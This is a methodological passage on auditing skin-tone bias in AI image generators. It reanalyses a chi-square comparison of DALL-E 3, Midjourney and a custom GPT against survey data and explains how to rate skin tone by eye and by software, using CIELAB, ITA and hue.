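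They also built a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with standing instructions, and told it to add a skin colour to each request it passed to DALL-E 3. For each picture, it had to run a short program that drew a random number from 1 to 100 and looked it up in a table of skin colours. Numbers up to 22 gave "extremely fair" skin, described as 1 on a range from white (1) to black (10). Numbers from 93 to 97 gave brown skin, described as 8. They set the bands to match the 2012 American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey of US voters in which interviewers had scored people on the Massey-Martin scale. The bands match the survey to within about a percentage point, except at the dark end, where 99 is in two bands by mistake.

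| Score | ANES 2012 | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney | Custom GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 439 | 42 | 56 | 31 |
| 2 | 471 | 40 | 42 | 28 |
| 3 | 293 | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| 4 | 223 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 154 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 130 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 129 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | 103 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,994 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Mean score | 3.47 | 1.79 | 1.44 | 2.74 |
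| Share at 6 or above | 20.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 11.0% |

Almost all the images from the two standard products showed pale skin. O'Malley and colleagues concluded that both products were biased and that the custom GPT had corrected the bias, since its images did not differ significantly from the survey. The first conclusion holds up well, but the second mostly reflects how they set up the test.

### Rebuilding the test

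O'Malley and colleagues used a chi-square goodness-of-fit test, which measures how far observed counts are from expected counts. For each of the ten points on the scale, the researcher subtracts the expected count from the observed count, squares the difference and divides the result by the expected count. Chi-square is the sum of these ten values.

For example, 22.0 percent of people in the survey scored 1, the lightest point, so 99 pictures that matched the survey would include about 21.8 at that point. Midjourney produced 56. The difference is 34.2, its square is about 1,170, and dividing that by 21.8 gives 53.7.

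| Score | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney | Custom GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6 | 53.7 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 12.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Chi-square | 66.15 | 120.38 | 17.35 |

These totals match the published ones (the rows are rounded). The test has nine degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of points, because the counts have to add up to the total. For a model that matched the survey exactly, chi-square would average about 9, and would exceed 16.9 in 5 percent of samples and 21.7 in 1 percent. The figures for DALL-E 3 and Midjourney are far too large to be due to chance.

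The custom GPT's 17.35 falls between the two limits. Its P value, the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the model matched the survey, is .04. The model passed because O'Malley and colleagues had set their threshold at .01, but it would have failed at the more common .05.

The .01 threshold was chosen to balance the two kinds of error. A strict threshold makes sense when a researcher wants to claim that a model is biased, because it guards against a false claim. But when the aim is to show that a fix has worked, the same threshold makes it easier to declare success, as does a sample too small to reveal a problem.

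O'Malley and colleagues' power calculation doesn't help much. Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size. They put it at 0.999 for a large difference, but they calculated it at the .05 threshold and then tested at .01. For a medium difference, which statisticians usually define as an effect size of 0.3, a chi-square test on 100 pictures across ten scale points has only a 28 percent chance of reaching significance at .01. They say that 100 pictures may be too few to uncover subtle biases.

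### What chi-square leaves out

Of 100 pictures from the custom GPT, 11 scored 6 or above, about half the survey's share of 20.8 percent. If the GPT's true share were also 20.8 percent, a sample of 100 would contain 11 or fewer such pictures about 8 times in 1,000. Counting equally large misses in the other direction raises that to about 18 in 1,000. This is much stronger evidence of a mismatch than the overall P value of .04, but the cut-off of 6 was chosen after the data were seen, which makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is.

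The chi-square test did not detect this because it ignores the order of the points. The custom GPT had too many pictures at points 1, 2 and 3, and too few at every point from 4 to 8. Shuffling the ten rows of the table would leave chi-square unchanged, so a shift of the whole distribution towards light skin counts for no more than the same gaps scattered at random along the scale.

A rank test uses the order of the skin-tone scores without assuming that the steps on the scale are equal. If one picture from the custom GPT and one survey respondent are drawn at random, and a tie counts as half, the picture is the darker of the two 41 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a perfect match. With 100 pictures, the P value for that gap is about .001, well below the threshold that O'Malley and colleagues set, so their corrected model would have failed this test.

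Some expected counts are also very small. If 100 pictures matched the survey, the expected count would be about 1.7 at point 9 and less than one at point 10. The chi-square test is an approximation that becomes unreliable when expected counts are small, and a common rule is to have at least 5 in most groups. Researchers usually merge neighbouring points to fix this, but the result then depends on which points they merge.

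| Grouping of the custom GPT's scores | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate points | 17.35 | 9 | .04 |
| Points 8 to 10 merged | 13.78 | 7 | .055 |
| Points 6 to 10 merged | 13.69 | 5 | .018 |
| Three groups: 1–3, 4–5 and 6–10 | 13.07 | 2 | .0015 |

The same 100 pictures pass at the .05 significance level, fail at .05 or fail at .01, depending on how they are grouped. Researchers should choose the groups before they see any scores, and report that they did so.

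Chi-square also grows with the number of pictures. A thousand pictures with the custom GPT's proportions would give 173.5, although the model would be no more biased. To measure the size of a mismatch, Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, use an alignment error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each group's observed and target shares. Zero means a perfect match, and the error doesn't grow just because the sample does. With the three groups in the last row of the table above and the survey as the target, the error is 0.24 for Midjourney, 0.19 for DALL-E 3 and 0.05 for the custom GPT. The custom GPT was a large improvement, but its pictures were still too light by the team's own standard. Anyone claiming a match should decide in advance what difference is acceptable, for example within 5 points of the survey's share at 6 or above, and then make enough pictures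 to check.

It isn't clear why the custom GPT fell short of its table, which specified skin at 6 or above for 21 percent of pictures. ChatGPT may sometimes have skipped the random draw, or DALL-E 3 may have drawn lighter skin than the description called for, as Dai and colleagues found with Qwen-Image when requests went against its default. The saved prompts would settle this by showing which tone ChatGPT passed to DALL-E 3 for each picture.

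### The survey as a yardstick

All of this takes the survey's distribution as correct, and there are good reasons to doubt that it describes US adults.

ANES's *2012 Time Series Study* interviewed 2,054 people face to face and deliberately included extra Black and Hispanic respondents so that researchers would have enough to study those groups. Weights restore the true proportions, and the study's documentation describes them as required for using the data as a representative cross-section. O'Malley and colleagues don't mention weights, and their reference counts are whole numbers that add up to 1,994, which suggests that they used the unweighted sample.

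The appendix to *Biased Interviewer Assessments of Respondent Knowledge Based on Perceptions of Skin Tone* reports 460 Black respondents whose interviewer was Black or white, and McCann, in *Are Lighter-Skinned Latinos More Likely to Identify as Republicans?*, reports about 450 Latinos. Together, these groups make up more than two fifths of the sample, much more than their share of US voters, so the unweighted skin-tone distribution is probably darker than the country's. Weighting also weakened the correlation McCann found between lighter skin and Republican identification among Latinos, from an already weak −.065 to −.038.

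In the ANES counts, 22 percent of people are at the lightest point of the scale. Wells reports that interviewers for the General Social Survey, using the same scale, put between a third and a half of people there. DALL-E 3's 44 percent at the lightest point would fall within that range if the General Social Survey were the reference.

The gap is just as wide at the dark end. In the 2024 General Social Survey, interviewers rated 1,247 people on the twelve-point version of PERLA (the *perla* variable). Going by the lightness of the swatches, points 8 to 12 cover about the same range as Massey-Martin 6 to 10, both starting at an L* of about 45. Only 94 people, or 7.5 percent, were rated 8 or higher. These counts are also unweighted, and interviewers using different scales may not follow the swatches closely, so the 7.5 percent figure is no better established than the 20.8 percent one. Compared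 with 7.5 percent, though, the custom GPT's 11 percent would be too high, if anything.

The finding about the standard products still holds. If only 7.5 percent of Americans had skin at 6 or above, a model that matched the population would have about a 1 in 2,200 chance of producing no images with skin that dark in 99 attempts, and about a 1 in 200 chance of producing one or none in 96. We can't tell from the audit whether the custom GPT produced too little dark skin, too much or about the right amount.

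The survey also scored people, whereas the audit scored pictures. ANES's *Skin Color Scale for (Face-to-Face Mode) Respondents and Pre-Election Interviewers* shows that interviewers memorised the scale and recorded the score after leaving the person's home, so they could see the person's face and hands during the interview. O'Malley and colleagues scored pictures of psoriasis, which forms raised, discoloured patches, so the rater has to judge the tone from whatever unaffected skin the model left in the picture.

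The survey and the audit also differ in the number of raters. Each survey respondent has one interviewer's score, while each picture has the median of three, which reduces the effect of any one rater's error. Errors spread scores out, so the survey's distribution will be wider than the pictures' even if the underlying skin tones are identical. This could account for some of the scores missing from the dark end of the audit's distribution. An auditor could compute the pictures' distribution from one rater at a time and check whether the conclusion changes.

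The age of the data matters less. ANES used the same scale again in 2016, but the US population didn't change enough in four years to explain any of the large gaps. The survey covers eligible voters, so it leaves out children and non-citizens.

### Which population to compare with

The right comparison population depends on what the pictures are for. A survey of US adults, even a perfectly weighted one, is only one option, and not an obvious one for pictures of psoriasis.

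The general population is the natural comparison for a neutral prompt, but it is hard to decide which population to use when a model is sold worldwide. O'Malley and colleagues, working at a medical school in Scotland, compared the model's images with American voters. They suggest adjusting separately for each region, which fits medical teaching because students mostly treat the people around them.

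When a prompt names a job, researchers often compare the pictures with the people who hold that job. Mucher and colleagues used US census figures for their occupations. Those figures record race, not skin tone, so they can't be compared directly with Massey-Martin or Monk scores. The same problem affects Nizam and Davis's system, in which a language model looks up the make-up of a profession and gives sources and a confidence score. In one example, it put doctors at 55.2 percent white, 19.7 percent Asian, 5.8 percent Black and 19.3 percent other. Nizam and Davis generated pictures in those proportions but calculated the alignment error only for targets set in skin tones.

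An auditor can estimate the missing distribution by multiplying each racial group's share of the profession by the share of that group with a given skin tone in a survey, then adding up the groups. This assumes that doctors of each race have the same range of tones as other people of that race. Hersch's wage results are a reason to doubt this, since lighter-skinned people may be over-represented in well-paid jobs within every group, which would make the estimate somewhat too dark for doctors.

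A profession's real make-up also reflects past discrimination. If few surgeons are Black because medical schools kept Black students out, a model that reproduces the present share is accurate, but it also repeats the result of that exclusion. Mucher and colleagues leave it to the institution using their audit to judge what is fair, which a measurement probably can't settle.

For images of a disease, patients are a more literal comparison group than the general population. If psoriasis is more common in lighter-skinned people, or doctors diagnose it more often in them, an accurate set of images would show lighter skin than the general population's. The audit of the two standard products would then overstate their bias.

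## Rating images by eye

The simplest way to score skin tone in a generated image is to have people compare the image with a chart of swatches and pick the closest one. The score is useful only if a second person would pick roughly the same swatch. People who rate photographs on a screen agree very well, but survey interviewers who score the same person two years apart agree poorly. An audit of generated images can come close to the agreement of on-screen raters, but some errors remain even in careful work.

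### Agreement under good conditions

Gordon and colleagues ran a controlled test at the University of Illinois at Chicago in 2018. They recruited 50 Asian, Black, Latino and white students with a wide range of skin tones, but a software fault reduced the sample to 46. Two staff members scored each student on both the Massey-Martin and PERLA scales while looking at the swatches on a tablet or laptop. The students also scored themselves. Staff then took readings from each student's inner forearm with two hand-held devices, the $1,000 Labby, which measures reflected light across the visible spectrum, and the $100 Nix Mini, which measures only certain wavelengths.

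The same study used 40 stock photographs, with five levels of darkness for each sex in each of the four groups. Five staff members, the students and 459 adults recruited online rated the photographs. The online raters practised first, saw them in random order and could not take part on a phone.

Gordon and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the pictures rather than from the raters. They used the version for absolute agreement, so a rater who scores everything one point darker than the others lowers the ICC. They counted .60 to .74 as good and .75 or more as excellent.

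| What people rated | Raters | Scale | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of all raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 5 staff | Massey-Martin | .91 | .98 |
| Photographs | 26 students | Massey-Martin | .86 | .99 |
| Photographs | 216 online adults | Massey-Martin | .83 | 1.00 |
| Photographs | 20 students | PERLA | .87 | .99 |
| Photographs | 222 online adults | PERLA | .85 | 1.00 |
| Students in person | 2 staff | Massey-Martin | .83 | .91 |
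| Students in person | 2 staff | PERLA | .84 | .91 |

These figures are high, and strangers online did nearly as well as people who worked on the study. Agreement was lower when students scored themselves on the Massey-Martin scale, at .71 with one staff member and .77 with the other.

The Massey-Martin and PERLA scales put people in almost the same order. Average scores correlated at .97 for the students and at least .98 for the photographs, with PERLA scores 1.0 to 1.5 points higher. The exception was very light skin, where photographs that scored 1 on Massey-Martin scored from 1 to 3 on PERLA.

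The raters' scores rose steadily as the devices' L* readings fell, but did not follow a* or b*. The devices did not fully agree with each other either. Their L* readings correlated at .95, but the Nix read about 6 points darker than the Labby, and their a* and b* readings correlated at less than .60.

Gordon and colleagues also checked whether the scores are socially meaningful. One group of online raters scored skin tone, and another judged how likely each person was to have faced discrimination when looking for a job. The two sets of ratings correlated at .85 for Massey-Martin and .86 for PERLA. For photographs of white women, the correlations were only .29 and .46, but there were just five of these photographs.

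### How many raters

Averaging several people's scores cancels part of each person's error. If one rater's ICC is *r*, the ICC of the average of *k* raters is *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*). When *r* is .83, the average of two raters has an ICC of 1.66 ÷ 1.83, or .91, and the average of three has an ICC of 2.49 ÷ 2.66, or .94.

The online raters' average scores for the 40 photographs had a standard deviation of 2.16 on the Massey-Martin scale. With an ICC of .83, this implies that one person's score typically differs from the group's average by about one point on the scale.

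| Raters per image | ICC of the average | Typical error in scale points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .83 | 1.0 |
| 2 | .91 | 0.7 |
| 3 | .94 | 0.6 |
| 5 | .96 | 0.4 |
| 10 | .98 | 0.3 |

If an audit reports a model's average tone, rating more images is better than having more people rate each image. Suppose a team has time for 300 ratings. If the errors are random and the tones vary as much as in those photographs, rating 300 images once gives a standard error of about 0.14 points, while rating 100 images three times gives about 0.22.

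The opposite can be true for the share of images above a cut-off, because random errors push images across it. If a model drew only people whose tone is 4, a single rater with normally distributed errors (standard deviation of one point) would score about 6 percent of its images 6 or above, and the audit would report dark skin that the model never drew. Averaging three raters' scores would lower this share to below half a percent.

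A good compromise for a large audit is to have every rater score the same 100 or so images, enough to estimate agreement, and divide the rest among the raters at random. For a small audit that reports the shares of different skin tones, three raters per image is a sensible minimum.

An ICC is hard to interpret unless the researchers say whether it describes one rater or an average of several. *Predictors of Biracial adolescent racial self‐categorization when confronted with monoracist demographic forms* (Vezaldenos, Rivas‐Drake and colleagues, 2025) used the Massey-Martin scale to rate yearbook photographs of students at two US high schools. At least three people from a pool of 30 rated each photograph. The team averaged their scores and reported an ICC of .98 for agreement between raters. If that describes the average of three raters, one rater's ICC would be about .94, higher than for any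 group in the Chicago test. If it describes the average of all 30, one rater's ICC would be only about .62.

The ICC also depends on how much skin tone varies across the pictures. Gordon and colleagues chose photographs to cover the whole range, which raises the ICC. For photographs of white people alone, the single-rater ICC fell below .60 for every group of raters on both scales, probably because the tones differed so little. With a one-point error, the ICC would be about .51 if the tones had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2.16. An auditor whose model draws nearly everyone with pale skin should therefore expect a low ICC even from careful raters, and should report the typical error in points beside it.

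### Why survey interviewers agree less

The General Social Survey scored some of the same people on the Massey-Martin scale in 2012 and 2014. *Reliability Concerns in Measuring Respondent Skin Tone by Interviewer Observation* (Hannon and DeFina, 2016) compared the two sets of scores. According to *Measuring Perceived Skin Color* (Abrajano, Elmendorf and Quinn), the ICC between the two years was .451 for Black respondents and .079 for Latinos. Among people who certainly had a different interviewer the second time, it was .279 and .003. Fewer than a quarter of the Black respondents placed in the three darkest categories in 2012 were placed in them again in 2014.

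Scores were also inconsistent in the 2016 American National Election Studies. Two interviewers gave the same Black or Latino respondent the same score less than 20 percent of the time. An interviewer who scored the same person again two months later repeated the earlier score less than 35 percent of the time, so differences between interviewers can't fully explain the inconsistency.

*The impact of interviewer effects on skin color assessment* (Cernat, Sakshaug and Castillo, 2019) found that interviewers accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in the AmericasBarometer's ratings in Latin America, with large differences between countries. Interviewers with darker skin gave darker ratings. Each interviewer met different people, though, so some of the 20 percent may reflect real differences between the places where they worked. Correcting for interviewers changed the study's regression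 results only slightly.

These surveys differ from the Chicago test in several ways. The US interviewers rated skin colour from memory of the swatches, whereas Gordon and colleagues showed the swatches during the rating and had raters judge the same person at the same time in the same light. Survey interviewers also know more about the person. *Beyond pigmentocracy* points out that AmericasBarometer interviewers record skin colour only after the interview, so what they noticed during the conversation may influence the score.

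Part of the gap arises because Hannon and DeFina report Black and Latino respondents separately, while the .83 to .91 from Chicago covers all four groups together, and skin tone varies much more across the four groups than within one. Within a single group, the online raters in the Chicago study still reached .60 or more for almost every combination of rater and photograph, excluding photographs of white people. The fair comparison is therefore roughly .60 or better against .28 and .00, which is still a very large difference.

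Images in an audit don't change between ratings, so the Chicago test is the better guide to what the audit's raters can achieve. The survey results matter more for the comparison population, whose scores contain all of these errors.

Annotators who rate images on a screen can still disagree. Cu and colleagues had three annotators score crops of the forehead and both cheeks for 90 hospital patients, on the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales. Each annotator scored every crop three times and was very consistent, with a reliability coefficient of .88 or more. But the ICC for the average of all three annotators was only .66 for Fitzpatrick and .64 for Monk, which implies an ICC of less than .40 for one annotator. The estimates are very uncertain with so few annotators, and the 95 percent interval for Fitzpatrick ran from .02 to .87.

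The three annotators agreed about which patients had darker skin but disagreed about which number to give them. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement on rank order, was .90 for Fitzpatrick and .85 for Monk. Two of the annotators matched each other fairly well, and the third matched neither. This is fixable, because a team can spot during practice anyone who uses the numbers differently. Asking one person to rate everything twice is a poor test, because that person may repeat the same scores and still differ by a point from everyone else.

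### Errors that more raters do not remove

The averaging formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. If all the raters err in the same direction, their average will be biased in that direction, and the bias will not show up in the ICC.

In Mark Hill's 2002 study of interviewers in several US cities, white interviewers scored Black respondents darker than Black interviewers did, and Black interviewers scored white respondents lighter than white interviewers did. Interviewers also saw more variety in skin colour within their own racial group.

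Abrajano and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs. They recruited 443 Black and 457 white Americans online, and each rated 24 head shots on the Massey-Martin scale. White raters scored Black faces 0.52 points darker than Black raters did, and white faces 0.23 points darker. In the psoriasis audit, DALL-E 3's average score was only 0.35 points above Midjourney's, so scores from two teams with different raters could easily differ by more than that.

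The pictures that come before a face also affect its score. Abrajano and colleagues showed some raters mainly white faces and others mainly Black faces, and compared their scores for randomly chosen faces mixed into the sequence. The raters shown mainly white faces scored these faces 0.48 points darker on average, and 0.63 points darker when a face came straight after five white faces.

If raters score two models' images in separate sittings, they will rate the set with lighter skin somewhat too dark and the set with darker skin somewhat too light, which shrinks the measured gap between the models. Mixing all the images in one random sequence solves this for comparisons between models, but not for comparisons with a survey, because the mix of faces still sets the general level of the scores. Abrajano and colleagues conclude that scores on the same scale may not be comparable across studies.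 An auditor can at least include the same already rated photographs in every audit and check whether their scores have changed.

Showing the swatches next to the face did not reduce either bias, but it raised the scores from 3.6 to 4.2 after Black faces and from 4.0 to 4.7 after white ones. This suggests that people score skin too light when they work from memory. Audits that keep the swatches in view may score skin about half a point darker than an interviewer working from memory would. If that holds for trained interviewers as well as online workers, an audit that finds a model's images lighter than the survey population probably understates the difference.

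Raters' scores can also depend on what they know about the person. Garcia and Abascal (2016), in *Colored Perceptions*, showed 560 US adults ten faces that could pass as either Hispanic or non-Hispanic white, each with a randomly chosen name. When a face had a distinctively Hispanic name, about a quarter of the raters scored it one tone darker on an 11-tone palette, even though the palette was on the same screen. The effect was larger for men's faces. Seeing a surname or nationality in an image's prompt could affect raters in the same way.

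One alternative is to show raters two pictures and ask which person is darker. Abrajano and colleagues found that these rankings were generally steadier across different raters and sequences but noisier in small samples, and only one of their comparisons was statistically significant. This method ranks the pictures without scoring them, so it can't compare a model with a population, but it could work well for testing whether one prompt gives darker skin than another.

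### Percent agreement and kappa

Some audits report only the percentage of images on which two raters agreed. This figure can be very high for a set of mostly light images even when the raters can't agree on which ones are dark. In the psoriasis audit, 92 of DALL-E 3's 96 scored images were at points 1 to 3, and two raters who labelled all 96 "light" without looking would have agreed 100 percent of the time.

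Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Suppose two raters sort two sets of 100 images into light and dark. Each rater calls 5 images dark in the first set and 50 in the second.

| | Mostly light set | Evenly split set |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose light | 91 | 46 |
| Both chose dark | 1 | 46 |
| They disagreed | 8 | 8 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
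| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | .16 | .84 |

For the mostly light set, the chance that both raters choose light is .95 × .95, and the chance that both choose dark is .05 × .05, which add up to .905. Kappa is then .015 ÷ .095, or .16. The raters agreed on only one of the nine images that at least one of them called dark, and agreement on these images matters most in an audit of dark skin.

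Kappa can also be misleading when dark images are rare, because a couple of images can change it greatly. If the raters had agreed on three dark images instead of one, with each still rating five as dark, kappa would have risen from .16 to .58. Researchers should therefore publish the counts behind it.

Plain kappa also penalises ratings of 2 and 3 as much as ratings of 2 and 9, which makes little sense on a ten-point scale. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for ratings that are close. With linear weights, the penalty is proportional to the distance between the ratings, so the penalty for a 2 and a 9 is seven times the penalty for a 2 and a 3. With squared weights, it is 49 times as large. The two versions can give quite different results for the same ratings, so researchers need to say which one they used.

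### A rating protocol

The screen is the first thing to control, because a dim or yellowish monitor changes how skin looks to the rater. Cu and colleagues let annotators use their own computers and acknowledge that this could have affected the results. Vezaldenos and colleagues showed the photograph and the chart side by side in a split screen, so that any fault in the monitor would affect both. This takes little effort, and every audit should do it. A team working in one place can also calibrate its monitors to the same brightness and colour settings. Online raters can't do that reliably, so researchers should at least exclude colour-blind people and anyone using a phone, as Gordon and colleagues did.

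Raters then need to practise on perhaps 20 images that cover the whole scale and don't come from the audit. The researchers should compare each rater's average with the others', since a rater can distort the results by consistently scoring well above or below the rest. Anyone whose average is off by a point or more should go through the practice images again with the team.

For the audit itself, each rater should see all the images, from every model and prompt, in a different random order. Repeating about a tenth of them later in the sequence will show how consistent each rater is. The researchers should remove prompts and model names from the file names. Raters may still guess the prompt from the picture, for instance if it shows a man in torn clothes sitting on a pavement, so it helps to crop the image to the head and neck. Cropping to a patch of cheek would hide even more, but would leave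 the rater little evidence for judging the light.

Raters also need to know where on the face to look. In the hospital study, annotators scored the right cheek about 0.3 points darker than the forehead on the Monk scale but scored the left cheek almost the same as the forehead, probably because the light came from one side. Raters should therefore choose an evenly lit part of the forehead or cheeks and ignore shadows, shiny spots, lips and blusher. Weir and colleagues found that in-person raters agreed most on the forearm, inner upper arm and abdomen (weighted kappa .80 at each), but few generated portraits show those parts.

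The raters should come from more than one racial group, and the team should record their backgrounds to check whether the groups' scores differ. Raters should all score a picture alone before anyone discusses it, because a confident colleague can sway the others and make agreement look higher than it was.

Researchers need to set the rule for settling disagreements before scoring starts. With three raters, the median is a simple choice, and the psoriasis audit used it. If the highest and lowest scores are three or more points apart, two more people can rate the image and the team can take the median of all five scores. If the scores still vary widely, the image is probably ambiguous, often because of its lighting, and the researchers should count it separately instead of forcing a score. Publishing every rater's score for every image, including any from a language model, lets other people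 apply a different rule and see whether the conclusion holds.

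## Measuring skin tone by software

An audit the size of Balestrio's would need 9,600 ratings by eye with three raters per image, so researchers with thousands of images usually use software. A typical program finds the face, discards everything that isn't skin, reduces the remaining pixels to one colour, and converts that colour to a number or a point on a scale. Unlike human raters, it gives the same result every time it measures the same image. But a bad rule at any step produces consistent errors, and there is no disagreement between raters to reveal them.

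### Finding the skin

A face detector draws a box around each face. Balestrio used a detector called RetinaFace and measured only the largest face in each image. RetinaFace found a face in all 3,200 images, probably because every prompt asked for a photorealistic picture. An audit of paintings or cartoons would probably lose some images because the detector would find no face in them.

The box also contains eyes, lips, hair and background, so the program needs a mask, a map of the pixels that count as skin. Balestrio's program used Google's MediaPipe Face Mesh, which places 468 points on a face. The program drew an outline around the cheeks, jaw and nose, then cut out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth. The points stop below the hairline, so the program extended the outline upwards and narrowed it to include the forehead but not the hair.

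Mucher and colleagues used a neural network that sorts every pixel into one of 19 classes, such as skin, hair or lips, and kept all the visible skin. This should cope better with a beard or a fringe than assuming where a typical face has bare skin. The network was trained on CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs, and Thong and colleagues classed about three quarters of those faces as light. A network trained on few dark faces may miss more of their skin, so auditors should check which pixels it labelled as skin on a few dozen dark faces before trusting the colours.

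Nizam and Davis cropped each image to the face and computed skin tone from the crop. They describe no mask to exclude hair, eyes and lips. Unless the software library they used removes these, a person with black hair would get a darker skin tone measurement than the same person with a shaved head.

### Choosing one colour for the face

The skin pixels in a portrait vary a lot, from shiny spots on the nose to shadow under the jaw. Mucher and colleagues took the mean of all of them. Balestrio used the k-means algorithm to group the pixels into four clusters of similar colour, then averaged the largest clusters, taking as many as needed to cover at least 36 percent of the skin. Thong and colleagues used five clusters, took the most common value in each, and averaged those values for the three lightest clusters, since the darkest ones tend to be shadow or facial hair.

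An invented example shows how far apart these rules can be. Suppose two portraits show the same person, one lit from the front and one from the side, and the skin mask contains these patches:

| Patch | L* | Lit from the front | Lit from the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny spots | 88 | 10% | 5% |
| Lit skin | 66 | 50% | 28% |
| Soft shade | 58 | 20% | 12% |
| Shadow | 45 | 15% | 50% |
| Stray hair | 20 | 5% | 5% |

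Each rule then gives the face a different lightness:

| Rule | Lit from the front | Lit from the side |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all pixels | 61.2 | 53.3 |
| Median | 66.0 | 45.0 |
| Largest of four clusters | 63.7 | 45.0 |
| Three lightest of five clusters | 66.8 | 66.3 |

The median and the largest-cluster rule work well until shadow covers half the face, when they return the colour of the shadow. The rule that Thong and colleagues use gives almost the same result with or without the shadow. But it always discards the two darkest clusters, even on an evenly lit face where they are skin, so it measures everyone as slightly lighter. This bias matters mainly when an audit compares a model's images with a population whose skin tones were measured by another method.

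Researchers can average the pixels before or after converting them to CIELAB, and the order makes little difference. For an equal mix of one skin colour and a shadow half as bright, the two orders gave L* values of 50.6 and 50.1.

### From pixel values to L*, a* and b*

Nearly all image files store colour as sRGB, with red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. A skin colour might be stored as (200, 150, 120).

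The stored values are not proportional to the amount of light, so the program first undoes the encoding. It divides each value by 255 to get *c*, then computes ((*c* + 0.055) ÷ 1.055)^2.4, or *c* ÷ 12.92 for very dark values (*c* at or below 0.04045). This gives 0.578 for red, 0.305 for green and 0.188 for blue.

The second step mixes these into three standard quantities, X, Y and Z, where Y is the brightness:

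X = 0.4125 × red + 0.3576 × green + 0.1804 × blue = 0.381

Y = 0.2127 × red + 0.7152 × green + 0.0722 × blue = 0.355

Z = 0.0193 × red + 0.1192 × green + 0.9503 × blue = 0.226

The third step divides each by its value for white (0.9505, 1 and 1.0888) and takes the cube root, which roughly matches how people perceive brightness. (Ratios below about 0.009 have their own straight-line formula.) The results are 0.7374 for X, 0.7077 for Y and 0.5921 for Z. Then:

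L* = 116 × 0.7077 − 16 = 66.1

a* = 500 × (0.7374 − 0.7077) = 14.9

b* = 200 × (0.7077 − 0.5921) = 23.1

An L* of 66.1 is above the usual cut-off of 60, so this counts as light skin.

Free software does the conversion in one line of code, but the output needs checking. Given ordinary 8-bit images, the OpenCV library rescales L* to run from 0 to 255 and adds 128 to a* and b*, so it would return about (169, 143, 151) for this colour. Putting those numbers straight into the formula for ITA, the usual single-number measure of skin tone, gives a plausible 38 degrees instead of the correct 35. The error is far larger for dark skin.

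### The individual typology angle

Chardon, Cretois and Hourseau introduced the individual typology angle (ITA) in 1991 to describe how skin tans:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*) × 180 ÷ π

For the example colour, 16.1 ÷ 23.1 is 0.697, and its arctangent is 34.9 degrees (34.8 without rounding). On a chart with b* on the horizontal axis and L* on the vertical axis, this is the angle between the horizontal and a line from the point where L* is 50 and b* is 0 to the colour. A larger angle means lighter skin.

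Researchers usually sort the angle into six classes. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a study of the clip-on devices that estimate blood oxygen, gives the cut-offs below. The last column shows which of the ten Monk swatches fall in each class, calculated from the colour codes Google publishes for the scale.

| Class | ITA | Monk swatches |
|---|---|---|
| Very light | 55° or more | 1 to 4 |
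| Light | 41° to 55° | 5 |
| Intermediate | 28° to 41° | none |
| Tan | 10° to 28° | 6 |
| Brown | −30° to 10° | 7 |
| Dark | below −30° | 8 to 10 |

The example colour is "intermediate", the one class with no Monk swatch.

According to *A colorimetric comparison of sunless with natural skin tan*, Chardon's original chart covered the skin colours of a large White sample, and its classes stopped at "brown". This may explain why the cut-offs are close together for light skin, while the "dark" class includes everything below −30 degrees.

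At the same L*, the formula classes a yellower face as darker if L* is above 50 and as lighter if L* is below 50. At an L* of 60, a face with a b* of 15 has an ITA of 34 degrees ("intermediate") and one with a b* of 25 has an ITA of 22 degrees ("tan"). At an L* of 40, the same two b* values give −34 degrees ("dark") and −22 degrees ("brown"). A model that gives its dark-skinned people yellower skin could therefore seem to have lightened them.

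ITA also doesn't account for redness, because a* isn't in the formula. If the example colour's a* fell from 14.9 to 4.9, the skin would look much less red, but its ITA would still be 34.9 degrees. Thong and colleagues note that Chardon's team acknowledged this limitation in 1991 and said that a* should be included for other populations.

Many audits turn ITA into a Fitzpatrick type, as Nizam and Davis did, with 28 degrees as the usual boundary between types I–III and IV–VI. Thong and colleagues call this mapping unreliable because it correlates poorly with expert labels. However, *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) found that automated ratings based on ITA agreed with human ratings about as well as two human raters agreed with each other. The same study found human raters somewhat inconsistent, so this is an easy standard to meet.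 For a new audit, L* is the better choice because it is simpler and yellowness doesn't affect it.

### Adding hue

Thong and colleagues recommend reporting a second number alongside lightness, the hue angle:

hue = arctan(b* ÷ a*) × 180 ÷ π

For the example colour, the hue angle is 57 degrees, just on the yellow side of the usual 55-degree boundary. With the lower a* of 4.9 it would be 78 degrees, so hue reflects the change in a*, which ITA does not. They pair hue with L* rather than with ITA because ITA and hue both contain b* and would partly measure the same thing.

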